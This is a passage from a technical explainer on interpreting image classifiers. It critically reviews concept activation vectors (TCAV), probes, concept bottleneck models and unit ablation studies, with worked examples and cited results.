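1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
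2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations *f*(*x*) of one layer for each picture *x*. In a convolutional layer, these include every channel at every position.
3. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, *v*.

The method works on a finished network and for concepts that nobody had in mind during training. Kim and colleagues then ask whether the concept matters to a class such as "zebra". Let *h* be the network's score for that class, as a function of the layer's activations. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for picture *x*, is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

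S(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score rises with each activation. If a layer had two activations and the zebra score were 3*a*₁ − *a*₂, the gradient would be (3, −1). With a CAV of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity would be 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, so moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

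The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that barely changes the zebra score can still have a TCAV score of 1. If the class score is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, as it is for the last hidden layer of most classifiers, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

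Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, "striped" vectors passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" vectors, which had at first seemed important, did not.

The test mainly shows that the result does not depend on the choice of random pictures. With 500 repetitions, it will also detect very small effects. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors from 0.5. Because every repetition uses the same concept pictures, the test cannot show whether those pictures share something besides the concept.

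Kim and colleagues found signs of this problem themselves. They sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because the CEO pictures included suits and ties.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had relied on. All four networks had recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some had relied more on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed these differences, but people who saw heat maps of the important pixels correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give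 50.

The experimenters made the two concepts easy to separate. For the caption vectors, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the word was the only remaining sign of a cab or cucumber. Concepts are rarely this easy to separate in ordinary photographs.

### When only the basketballs are orange

Suppose a researcher who wants a vector for "basketball" collects pictures of orange basketballs and random pictures that show nothing orange. Suppose also that the layer has only two activations, one for orange surfaces and one for the shape and seams of a basketball. An orange basketball produces activations of 3 and 1, and the other pictures produce 0 for both.

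The vector (1, 0), which stands for "orange", separates the two sets perfectly. So does (0, 1), which stands for "basketball". A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the sets chooses the direction from (0, 0) to (3, 1), which is the vector (0.95, 0.32). This vector is mostly "orange" because orange is the stronger signal.

New pictures expose the mistake. The halfway cut-off for this vector is 1.58.

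| Picture | Orange | Basketball | Total with first vector | Total after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange basketball | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Traffic cone | 3 | 0 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Blue basketball | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Grey car | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The first vector classifies the cone as an example of the concept, but not the blue basketball. If the researcher adds cones to the random pictures and blue basketballs to the concept pictures, the gap between the two sets is widest along (0, 1), and the last column shows the result.

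Without those pictures, neither high accuracy nor the t-test would reveal the problem, because every repetition would use the same orange basketballs and produce nearly the same vector. If the network recognised traffic cones partly by their colour, TCAV would consistently indicate, with statistical significance, that "basketball" matters for traffic cones.

Orange is only one rival. Each of the others needs its own pictures.

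| Rival property | Pictures without a basketball | Pictures with a basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | Traffic cones, pumpkins | Blue or grey basketballs |
| Round | Melons, footballs | Basketballs with only a small part visible |
| Players in jerseys | Volleyball matches | A basketball on a garage shelf |
| A court | An empty court | A basketball on a lawn |

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) suggests that jerseys and socks may confound the recognition of different kinds of ball. *FaCT* (2025) describes a network that confused basketball with volleyball. Features for jerseys, limbs and the ball contributed to both outputs.

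Researchers can also compare paired images that differ in one attribute, such as the same basketball in two colours. But they have to think of each rival property before they can test it, and there is no obvious limit to how many there are.

### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be when it has learned only from what accompanies a concept. They used 148 kinds of object from Broden and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

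All 148 probes classified their training pictures perfectly, but this is very weak evidence that they found anything general. In a space with at least 99 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any set of 100 points into any two groups, and this layer has roughly 100,000 activations per picture. Whether a probe generalizes can only be tested on pictures outside its training set.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then ran the probe for "horse", for example, on more pictures without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without horses, so the second probe never trained on a picture labelled "horse". On new pictures with and without the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the second probes 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The second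 probes' advantage over chance was about three-quarters as large as that of the ordinary probes.

The paired vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious features. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the first probe was used to select the second probe's training pictures. A classifier trained on another's selections will tend to resemble it, even if the first was unsound. Some of the false positives may also show a horse that nobody labelled. The accuracy result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a score near 80 per cent cannot by itself establish that a vector represents horses.

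Annotations that mark regions of a picture can produce a better concept vector than labels for the whole picture. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained the "car" vector on whole-picture labels, it responded to roads, plants and buildings as well as cars. When they trained it to match the marked regions, it responded more to shiny car parts. A vector that also responds to other things can still partly capture its concept. With every type of probe they tried, moving the activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with close to 50 per cent for most other classes.

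### One network, two probe datasets

If a vector partly reflects what appears alongside a concept in the pictures, changing the pictures should change the vector. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They tried three kinds of explanation on a single ResNet-18 scene classifier and compared two parts of Broden as probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures).

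One was Network Dissection. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two datasets.

| Unit | Name from ADE20k (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 384 | Washer (0.043) | Bicycle (0.201) |

The names for unit 9 are compatible, and those for unit 435 are a familiar pairing of an object and its surroundings. Unit 384 might respond to circles, since washing machines and bicycles both have them, but no one would guess this from only one of the two names. Some units may respond to several unrelated things, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a name from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold in the other.

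They also trained a concept vector on each of the two datasets for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The vectors worked well on the dataset they were trained on, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock" it was slightly negative. One reason may be that the datasets differ in how often concepts appear. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k.

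A similarity of 0.08 rules out treating either vector as the only direction for "rock" in this network, but it does not prove that the two vectors stand for different things. Many directions in a high-dimensional space can separate the same pictures, so two vectors trained on different samples from one dataset might also differ considerably.

The third method explained the classifier's choice of a scene as a weighted sum of the labelled concepts in the picture. The most important concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the probe dataset was ADE20k, but plaything and road when it was Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but they acknowledge that few datasets have the necessary labels.

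### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bedroom by the bed" is correct only if the network can recognise beds. To test whether a network can recognise such concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for them on the features of a ResNet-18. They scored the probes by average precision, adjusted as if every concept were as rare as a class. The median score was 7.6 per cent for Broden concepts, against 37.5 per cent for the scene classes they are used to explain. For the bird dataset CUB, the medians were 2.3 per cent for attributes and 65.9 per cent for species.

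The pattern also appeared within individual explanations. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, and all five concepts that explained it scored lower, from 39.9 for toilet to 9.6 for screen door. In each of the ten scenes that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, at least one of the top five concepts scored lower than the scene itself.

The comparison favours the classes because all the scene classifier's layers were trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept probes used features from a network trained for something else. A network could also combine weak evidence of a bed, pillows and lamps without detecting any of them reliably. Still, if a probe can hardly predict a concept from the features, the network probably does not recognise the class by first recognising that concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

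### Differences between layers, mixtures and positions

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied three ways a concept vector can mislead even on a suitable dataset. They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, so that they would know the right answers in advance. Each picture contains several simple objects. The researcher controls each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and decides which combinations define a class.

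Nicolson and colleagues first examined whether concept vectors from different layers can have the same effect on a network. If *f* turns the activations *a* of one layer into those of a later one, the layers' concept vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ have the same effect when *f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂ for every picture. The researchers prove that, when *f* is smooth, this requires *f* to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly each time *a* moves by *v*₁. A neural network is very unlikely to satisfy this. In a ResNet-50, "striped" vectors from different layers matched better than random vectors did, but a mismatch remained even when the researchers adjusted one vector to fit the other.

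Exact equality is a demanding standard, so it matters more whether TCAV scores from different layers disagree, and they usually did not. For 14 per cent of the combinations of concept and class in the ResNet-50, the scores from at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest on whether the concept raised or lowered the class score. For tigers, the score from one late layer suggested that stripes mattered and scores from earlier layers suggested that they did not, although the "striped" probes were over 96 per cent accurate in every layer tested. A researcher who tests only one layer could therefore report either result.

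A vector trained for one concept can also reflect another. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on pictures in which colour and shape were independent, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. Both networks learned to find striped triangles. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score, because its vector was similar to the vector for "triangle".

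Nicolson and colleagues call the high score for "red" misleading because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. This shows the network does not need red, but it could still treat red as extra evidence, since every red object in its training pictures was a triangle. Testing it on pictures of red striped squares, which the training set excluded, would help show whether it does.

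A vector can encode position in the same way. When the concept pictures had stripes only on the left, the resulting vector had large weights only for positions on the left. An accurate name for it would be "stripes on the left", a concept that few datasets label. Nicolson and colleagues also used this effect to test whether a network treats stripes differently depending on where they are, by training a separate vector for each side.

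Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. With random pictures as the contrast set, probes for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. When the contrast set contained skin pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. But the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any others. The researchers suspect this happened because the two vectors shared contrast pictures.

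The TCAV scores still looked plausible. They were mostly consistent across layers, and the irregular signs that doctors associate with melanoma seemed to raise the melanoma score. Nicolson and colleagues chose not to interpret the scores because they had no confidence that the vectors represented the concepts. Someone who checked only whether the results made medical sense would have accepted the vectors.

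### Reading out a label and using it

If all these problems are solved and a probe does pick out horses, then information about horses can be read out from the layer's activations, as Harding's Information criterion requires. This does not show that later layers use that information.

Suppose a network has two activations: *a*₁ depends on whether a picture shows grass, and *a*₂ on whether it shows a horse. The output is *a*₁ alone. A probe can identify horses perfectly from *a*₂, yet deleting *a*₂ would not change the output. TCAV can detect this if the "horse" vector is (0, 1), because the gradient is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is therefore 0. But if most of the horse pictures also show grass, the vector might be (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity would then be 0.71, which would wrongly suggest that the output depends on whether there is a horse.

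A flexible probe can compute a label that the layer does not represent in any simple form. The LessWrong post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* describes this as a move from "the model represents X" to "the probe can compute X" from other features. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although they can also combine thousands of features.

Researchers can use a control task to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the network. The task keeps the pictures and the probe but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For "striped", a researcher could toss a coin for each ImageNet class and give all its pictures the same label, so that zebras and teapots might be "yes" and tigers "no". The probe would then be trained on some pictures from each class and tested on others. If it predicts these labels as well as it predicts "striped", it may be recognising classes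 and learning which answer goes with each. The evidence for a representation of stripes is how much more accurately the probe predicts "striped" than the arbitrary labels.

Another control is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Even random layers preserve much of the information in the pixels, so a probe may detect colours or simple textures in them. If a probe reaches 90 per cent accuracy on the trained network and 85 per cent on the random one, training accounts for only 5 percentage points of the accuracy.

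Probing the raw input serves a similar purpose. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, a blog post by mikkeyboi, describes a sentiment probe that reached full accuracy at the first measured layer of a language model, so the network did not have to build anything for the probe to succeed. Kim and colleagues found that colour probes were likewise accurate throughout the networks they examined, while probes for objects and people improved in later layers.

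These controls can show that training made a label easier to read, but they still say nothing about use.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers can also design a network that must use the annotated concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the annotations, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked beak", with one trained unit for each. Unlike a hidden unit, each of these units has a known target. A final layer then predicts the class, such as the species, from those units alone. A user can see which attributes led to the answer and correct any attribute the model got wrong.

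The unit seems to satisfy both of Freiesleben's conditions, since it is active when the attribute is present and changing it can change the predicted species. But it is still unclear whether the unit responds to the attribute or to something that accompanies it.

The usual training labels for CUB cannot show whether a unit detects an attribute or recognises the species that have it. Because CUB's annotations are noisy, researchers often take a majority vote for each species and give all its pictures the same attributes. Every picture of a blue jay is then labelled as having a blue crown, even if the crown is hidden. A unit could match these labels perfectly by recognising the blue-crowned species, without responding to crowns. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) checked 17 attributes and found that only 57.5 per cent of the pictures given an attribute by the species vote also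 have it in their own annotation.

Attributes that occur together cause another problem. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) used synthetic pictures of 3D shapes and found that a model may learn only one of two strongly correlated concepts and use it to predict the other.

Concept units can also carry information beyond their labels, a problem called leakage. Suppose two species have identical attributes, but the unit for "yellow belly" has an activation of 0.90 on one and 0.95 on the other. A human reader would take both values as yes, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. The model would then name the species correctly for a reason not shown in the list of attributes. Rounding every unit to 0 or 1 before the final layer removes such differences, and a fall in accuracy would show how much the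 model had depended on them. Bader and colleagues report that much of the research on these models concerns leakage, and that one study links it to training with graded labels instead of yes-or-no labels.

Some units respond to the wrong part of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Raman and colleagues in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from areas far from the relevant object. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) reports similar faults in a variant that uses concept vectors instead of trained units and so can be added to a finished network. On CUB, the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were often absent from the picture. When they were present, the map of where a concept was active often covered the whole bird or the wrong part of it.

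### Birds with unusual attributes

A direct test is to show a model a familiar bird with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A unit that follows crown colour should respond to the yellow, while one that follows the species should still respond as if the crown were blue.

Bader and colleagues made 38,400 pictures of birds with an altered feature for their benchmark, SUB. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the altered blue jay and one of some bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps of generation, they averaged the two pictures wherever these were similar. They then generated the rest of each picture separately and kept only the blue jay.

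The dataset started with 33 species and 45 attributes, with 500 generated pictures for each combination. A model that answers questions about images selected the best 50, and people then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and combinations. This left 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

The table gives results for the 17 attributes that concept bottleneck models usually train on. The second column shows how often a model detected the new attribute, and the third shows how often it still detected the one the researchers had replaced.

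| Model | New attribute found | Old attribute reported | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Parts trained separately, with each picture's own labels | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Separate model for each attribute | 0.4% | 0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
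| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The first two models predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one, as one would expect if their units mostly follow the species. Their accuracy on CUB also suggests this, since their predictions matched the species-level labels about 96 per cent of the time, whereas annotations by people who had looked at each picture matched those labels only 79.4 per cent of the time.

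Bader and colleagues emphasise that no model detected the new attribute in even half the pictures, the rate expected from random yes-or-no guesses. This comparison is a little harsh, because a unit that rarely outputs yes will score below 50 per cent even if its outputs depend on the right thing. The separate models for each attribute, a remedy proposed by Heidemann and colleagues, almost always output no, so their results are weak evidence of what they respond to. The concept embedding model, which uses a vector of activations for each attribute instead of a single unit, predicted the new attribute over three times as often as the old one. It is unreliable, but seems to respond to the picture to some extent.

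The pictures are synthetic, which could confuse models trained on photographs, so Bader and colleagues used only species whose generated pictures an existing bird classifier always named correctly. General-purpose models trained on large collections of images and text also had difficulty. When they had to choose among all the options for an attribute, the best of six found the new one 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent expected by chance and 92.4 per cent for people. In 18 to 27 per cent of the pictures, each of the six models chose the attribute that had been replaced.

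## Whether a unit that responds to a class is used to recognise it

Finding that a label can be read from a layer, or that a single unit closely matches it, does not show that the network uses that information. To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers usually ablate it. They hold the unit at the same value for every picture, leave the rest of the network alone and measure how the answers change. This is the standard test of Freiesleben's second condition for representation, that the unit has a functional role.

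*LINE* (2026) describes a test that changed the picture instead of the unit. When an image-editing model removed a volcano or a steam train from photographs, the activation of the unit named for that object fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence about what activates the units, but a unit with no influence on the output could show the same drop.

### Choosing the replacement value

The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. If a unit has an activation of 4 on zebras and 0 on horses, setting it to 0 on a zebra picture gives later layers evidence for a horse. Setting it to 2, the mean if the two animals are equally common, gives no evidence for either animal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, places such interventions on a scale where 1 leaves the class signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Setting this unit to zero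 on a zebra picture would count as −1.

Low activations can also carry information. According to *What is Missing?* (2026), ImageNet channels that matter for one class often become less active when a picture contains something from a closely related class. Setting such a channel to zero could therefore imitate the presence of the related class.

Setting units to their mean can do more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos and colleagues found this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. One possible reason is that many units, like the Monarch butterfly unit, are inactive on most pictures. Setting such a unit to zero doesn't change the network's response to those pictures, while setting it to its mean slightly changes the response to nearly every picture.

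For the same reason, setting a unit's activation to zero tends to change it less if the unit is selective than if it is active on everything. If ablating a selective unit reduces accuracy less, that may be partly because the ablation made a smaller change.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested whether the damage from disrupting part of a network depends on what that part computes. They replaced the output of each block, a much larger part than a unit, with its mean. For comparison, they made a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled it among the channels so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the two changes reduced the accuracy of the smallest MambaVision network almost equally; the average difference was between −0.044 and 0.016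 percentage points. In another network, DeiT-Small, replacing a block's output with its mean reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. A loss of accuracy may therefore reflect only the network's sensitivity to any disturbance at that point.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most class-selective units are also the most important. They used a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and compared the increase in the network's error with the unit's class selectivity index.

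A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where more selective units mattered less. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of how networks work.

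*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in two other networks. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, and deleting unselective ones reduced it. Even so, the networks performed best with both kinds of unit.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. For example, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 per cent. For more than half of the units in that layer,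 removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent.

The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy averages over all classes. If the bed unit's losses are percentage points, those on hostels and bedrooms add up to 38, which lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.10 points. Removing a unit that helped every class by one point would lower the average by 1 point, about ten times as much. Measured by overall accuracy, units that help a little with every class therefore look more important than units that help with only a few, as class-selective units are likely to do. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units tended to cause smaller overall losses but larger losses on the class most affected.

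Averaging explains less of the difference for datasets with only ten classes, where a loss of 23 points on one class would still lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points. Batch normalisation may also have contributed to the difference. Morcos and colleagues generally used it in their convolutional networks, and when Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, single units had less effect on the classes they affected most.

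With 365 classes and 200 test pictures in each, some class will probably lose accuracy by chance, so a drop in the worst-affected class does not by itself show that the removed unit was used to recognise it. Zhou and colleagues checked this by rotating the layer's activations at random, removing one of the resulting mixtures of units, rotating the rest back, and again recording the largest loss on any class. Removing single units caused larger losses than removing random mixtures, so chance alone does not explain the result.

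They also tested whether a unit's labels could be used to predict which class would suffer most from its removal. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. It predicted the right class 38.7 per cent of the time from the units' IoU scores for Broden's concepts, and 38.1 per cent from their class selectivity. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time. A unit's match with labels is therefore useful evidence of which classes depend on it, but for most units it did not identify the class that depended on it most.

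### Removing sets of units

Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units from the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier that contains unit 150. For each scene class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced the classifier's balanced accuracy at telling that class from all other scenes. They used training pictures for the ranking and validation pictures to measure how removing groups affected the same accuracy, so chance effects in the ranking could not inflate the results.

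| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network almost never mistook another scene for a ski resort, these figures mean that it recognised about 63 per cent of ski resorts when intact, 28 per cent without the top four units and 7 per cent without the top 20.

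Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern to the one for ski resorts when they repeated the experiment for all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 per cent. The network therefore relies mainly on a small part of the layer to recognise any one class.

The link to labels is less direct, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance and looked up their labels afterwards. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is plausible, but people could connect ski resorts with many other words. The comparison across all the units in the layer is stronger evidence, because units that ranked among the top four for many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores with their labels.

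Even then, ablation shows that a unit matters, but not what it detects. If the "snow" unit responded to any large white surface, removing it would still hurt accuracy on ski resorts. A more specific test would compare the loss of accuracy on pictures of ski resorts covered in snow with the loss on pictures of ski resorts in summer. Similarly, if unit 150 detects airplanes, removing it should reduce accuracy mainly on runway and hangar pictures that contain an airplane, and much less on pictures of empty runways.

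### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because it removes them from a network whose other weights developed alongside them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added class selectivity to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ *y*_c log(*ŷ*_c) − α*μ*_SI

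The first term is the ordinary classification error, where *y*_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*_c is the probability the network gives class *c*. The second contains *μ*_SI, the average selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that large layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

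They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The third column converts the index into a unit's mean activation on all other classes as a share of its mean activation on its top class.

| α | Average selectivity index | Activation on other classes, for a unit with this index | Test accuracy |
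|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 48% | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 64% | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 79% | About the same as at 0 |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by 2 points, and the network could lose two-thirds of its selectivity without becoming less accurate. Other networks benefited less. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at an α of 5 the accuracy of ResNet-18 was only about 25 per cent.

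The penalty could move class selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the mixture with the highest class selectivity. The maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to mixtures, but it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. Strongly class-selective mixtures therefore remained available near the output, even when single units were much less selective.

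These results show that a network can be trained to classify pictures well with little class selectivity in its units. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, because training with the penalty produces a different network, which may solve the task in another way. The results are therefore compatible with the large losses that Zhou and colleagues found when they removed selective units after training.

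The experiment also measured selectivity for classes, not for concepts in general. A unit for something that appears in most classes, such as blue sky, could have a low index and avoid the penalty. But the penalty still discourages most units for particular objects or parts, since a unit equally active on 20 of the 200 classes and silent on the rest would have an index of 0.83. Leavitt and Morcos add that their results come only from image classifiers and may depend on peculiarities of the benchmark datasets.

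### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without selective units, why does ordinary training produce them? To investigate, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ten copies of a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through the training pictures. During the first epoch, selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's modules (successive groups of layers). It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

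To measure how much selective units mattered, the researchers set the units in a module to zero, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the fully trained network, removing selective units did less harm than removing random ones in the first three modules, but more harm in the last. Selective units in the first and third modules mattered more in the early epochs than later, although even then removing random units did more harm.

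The comparison with random units may partly reflect the size of the disturbance, since setting a mostly inactive unit to zero changes the network's activity for few pictures. A control like Kousar and Zia's could test this. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because removing selective units in the last module did more damage than removing random ones. This result also fits the other ablation studies. Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues found their clearest effects in the last convolutional layer, while the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported came mostly from early layers.

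Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three modules at different times, using Leavitt and Morcos's method with an α of −20. Networks penalised from the start finished with clearly lower accuracy. Those penalised only after the first epoch or later did almost as well as ordinary networks. The researchers conclude that selective units help the network learn at the very beginning of training, and that the selective units found in these modules later in training are largely left over from this period.

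The timing result is strong evidence that suppressing selectivity in the first epoch does harm, but it does not show why. A penalty this strong could also interfere with an untrained network in other ways. With an α of −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first few epochs, networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs, so early suppression did not do permanent damage. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

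In a trained network, a unit can match a label partly because of its role in an earlier stage of learning, so a researcher who finds a class-selective unit in an early layer cannot assume that the finished classifier still depends on it.

### The "fishing" neurons

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of units with a name but no measurable role. Its method takes the pictures that activate a unit most, captions them with one model, and uses a language model to summarise what the captions share into candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes new pictures from each candidate, and the method picks a description mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the unit.

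Bai and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest, river and highway. In one late layer, 41.65 per cent of the units had names related to fishing, and another 29.74 per cent had names involving pink or purple. If the layer has the usual 2,048 channels, these groups contain 853 and 609 units. The table shows accuracy after removing each group.

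| Land cover | No removal | "Fishing" removed | "Pink" and "purple" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual crop | 95.00% | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| River | 92.80% | 92.80% | 76.00% |
| Highway | 96.00% | 96.00% | 62.00% |
| Permanent crop | 90.80% | 90.80% | 18.80% |
| Each of the other six | 91.50–98.67% | Unchanged | 0% |
| Average | 95.26% | 95.26% | 24.33% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task. If these 853 units had even a slight influence, removing them would normally change the answer on a few borderline pictures, but all ten accuracies stayed the same to two decimal places. The simplest explanation is that the units were already at zero on satellite images.

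The name could then have come from the probe dataset, which combined EuroSAT with Broden and ImageNet. The units may respond to kinds of photographs that the classifier never has to sort. Or they may be inactive on every picture, so that all pictures tie for the highest activation and a program could select the same ones for every unit. That would explain why so many units share a name, and it might explain the name itself, since ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish often pictured in an angler's hands. Anyone with the network could check by recording the units' activations on EuroSAT and on the selected photographs.

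The pink and purple units clearly matter to the classifier, but the experiment does not show that it relies on those colours. If the fishing units are inactive, the pink and purple group makes up about half of the layer's active units, and removing a random half might also ruin the classifier. Bai and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence of spurious correlations between these colours and land cover. Supporting that interpretation would require removing other groups of 609 active units and, separately, changing the colours in the pictures.

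### When several units do the same job

A unit can also seem unimportant because others do the same job. This may be true of the many ResNet units labelled "airplane". If so, testing them individually would suggest that the network uses none of them.

A hypothetical network has three units, A, B and C, that are each active for every airplane image and no others. The network outputs "airplane" if A or B is active. C has no connection to the output.

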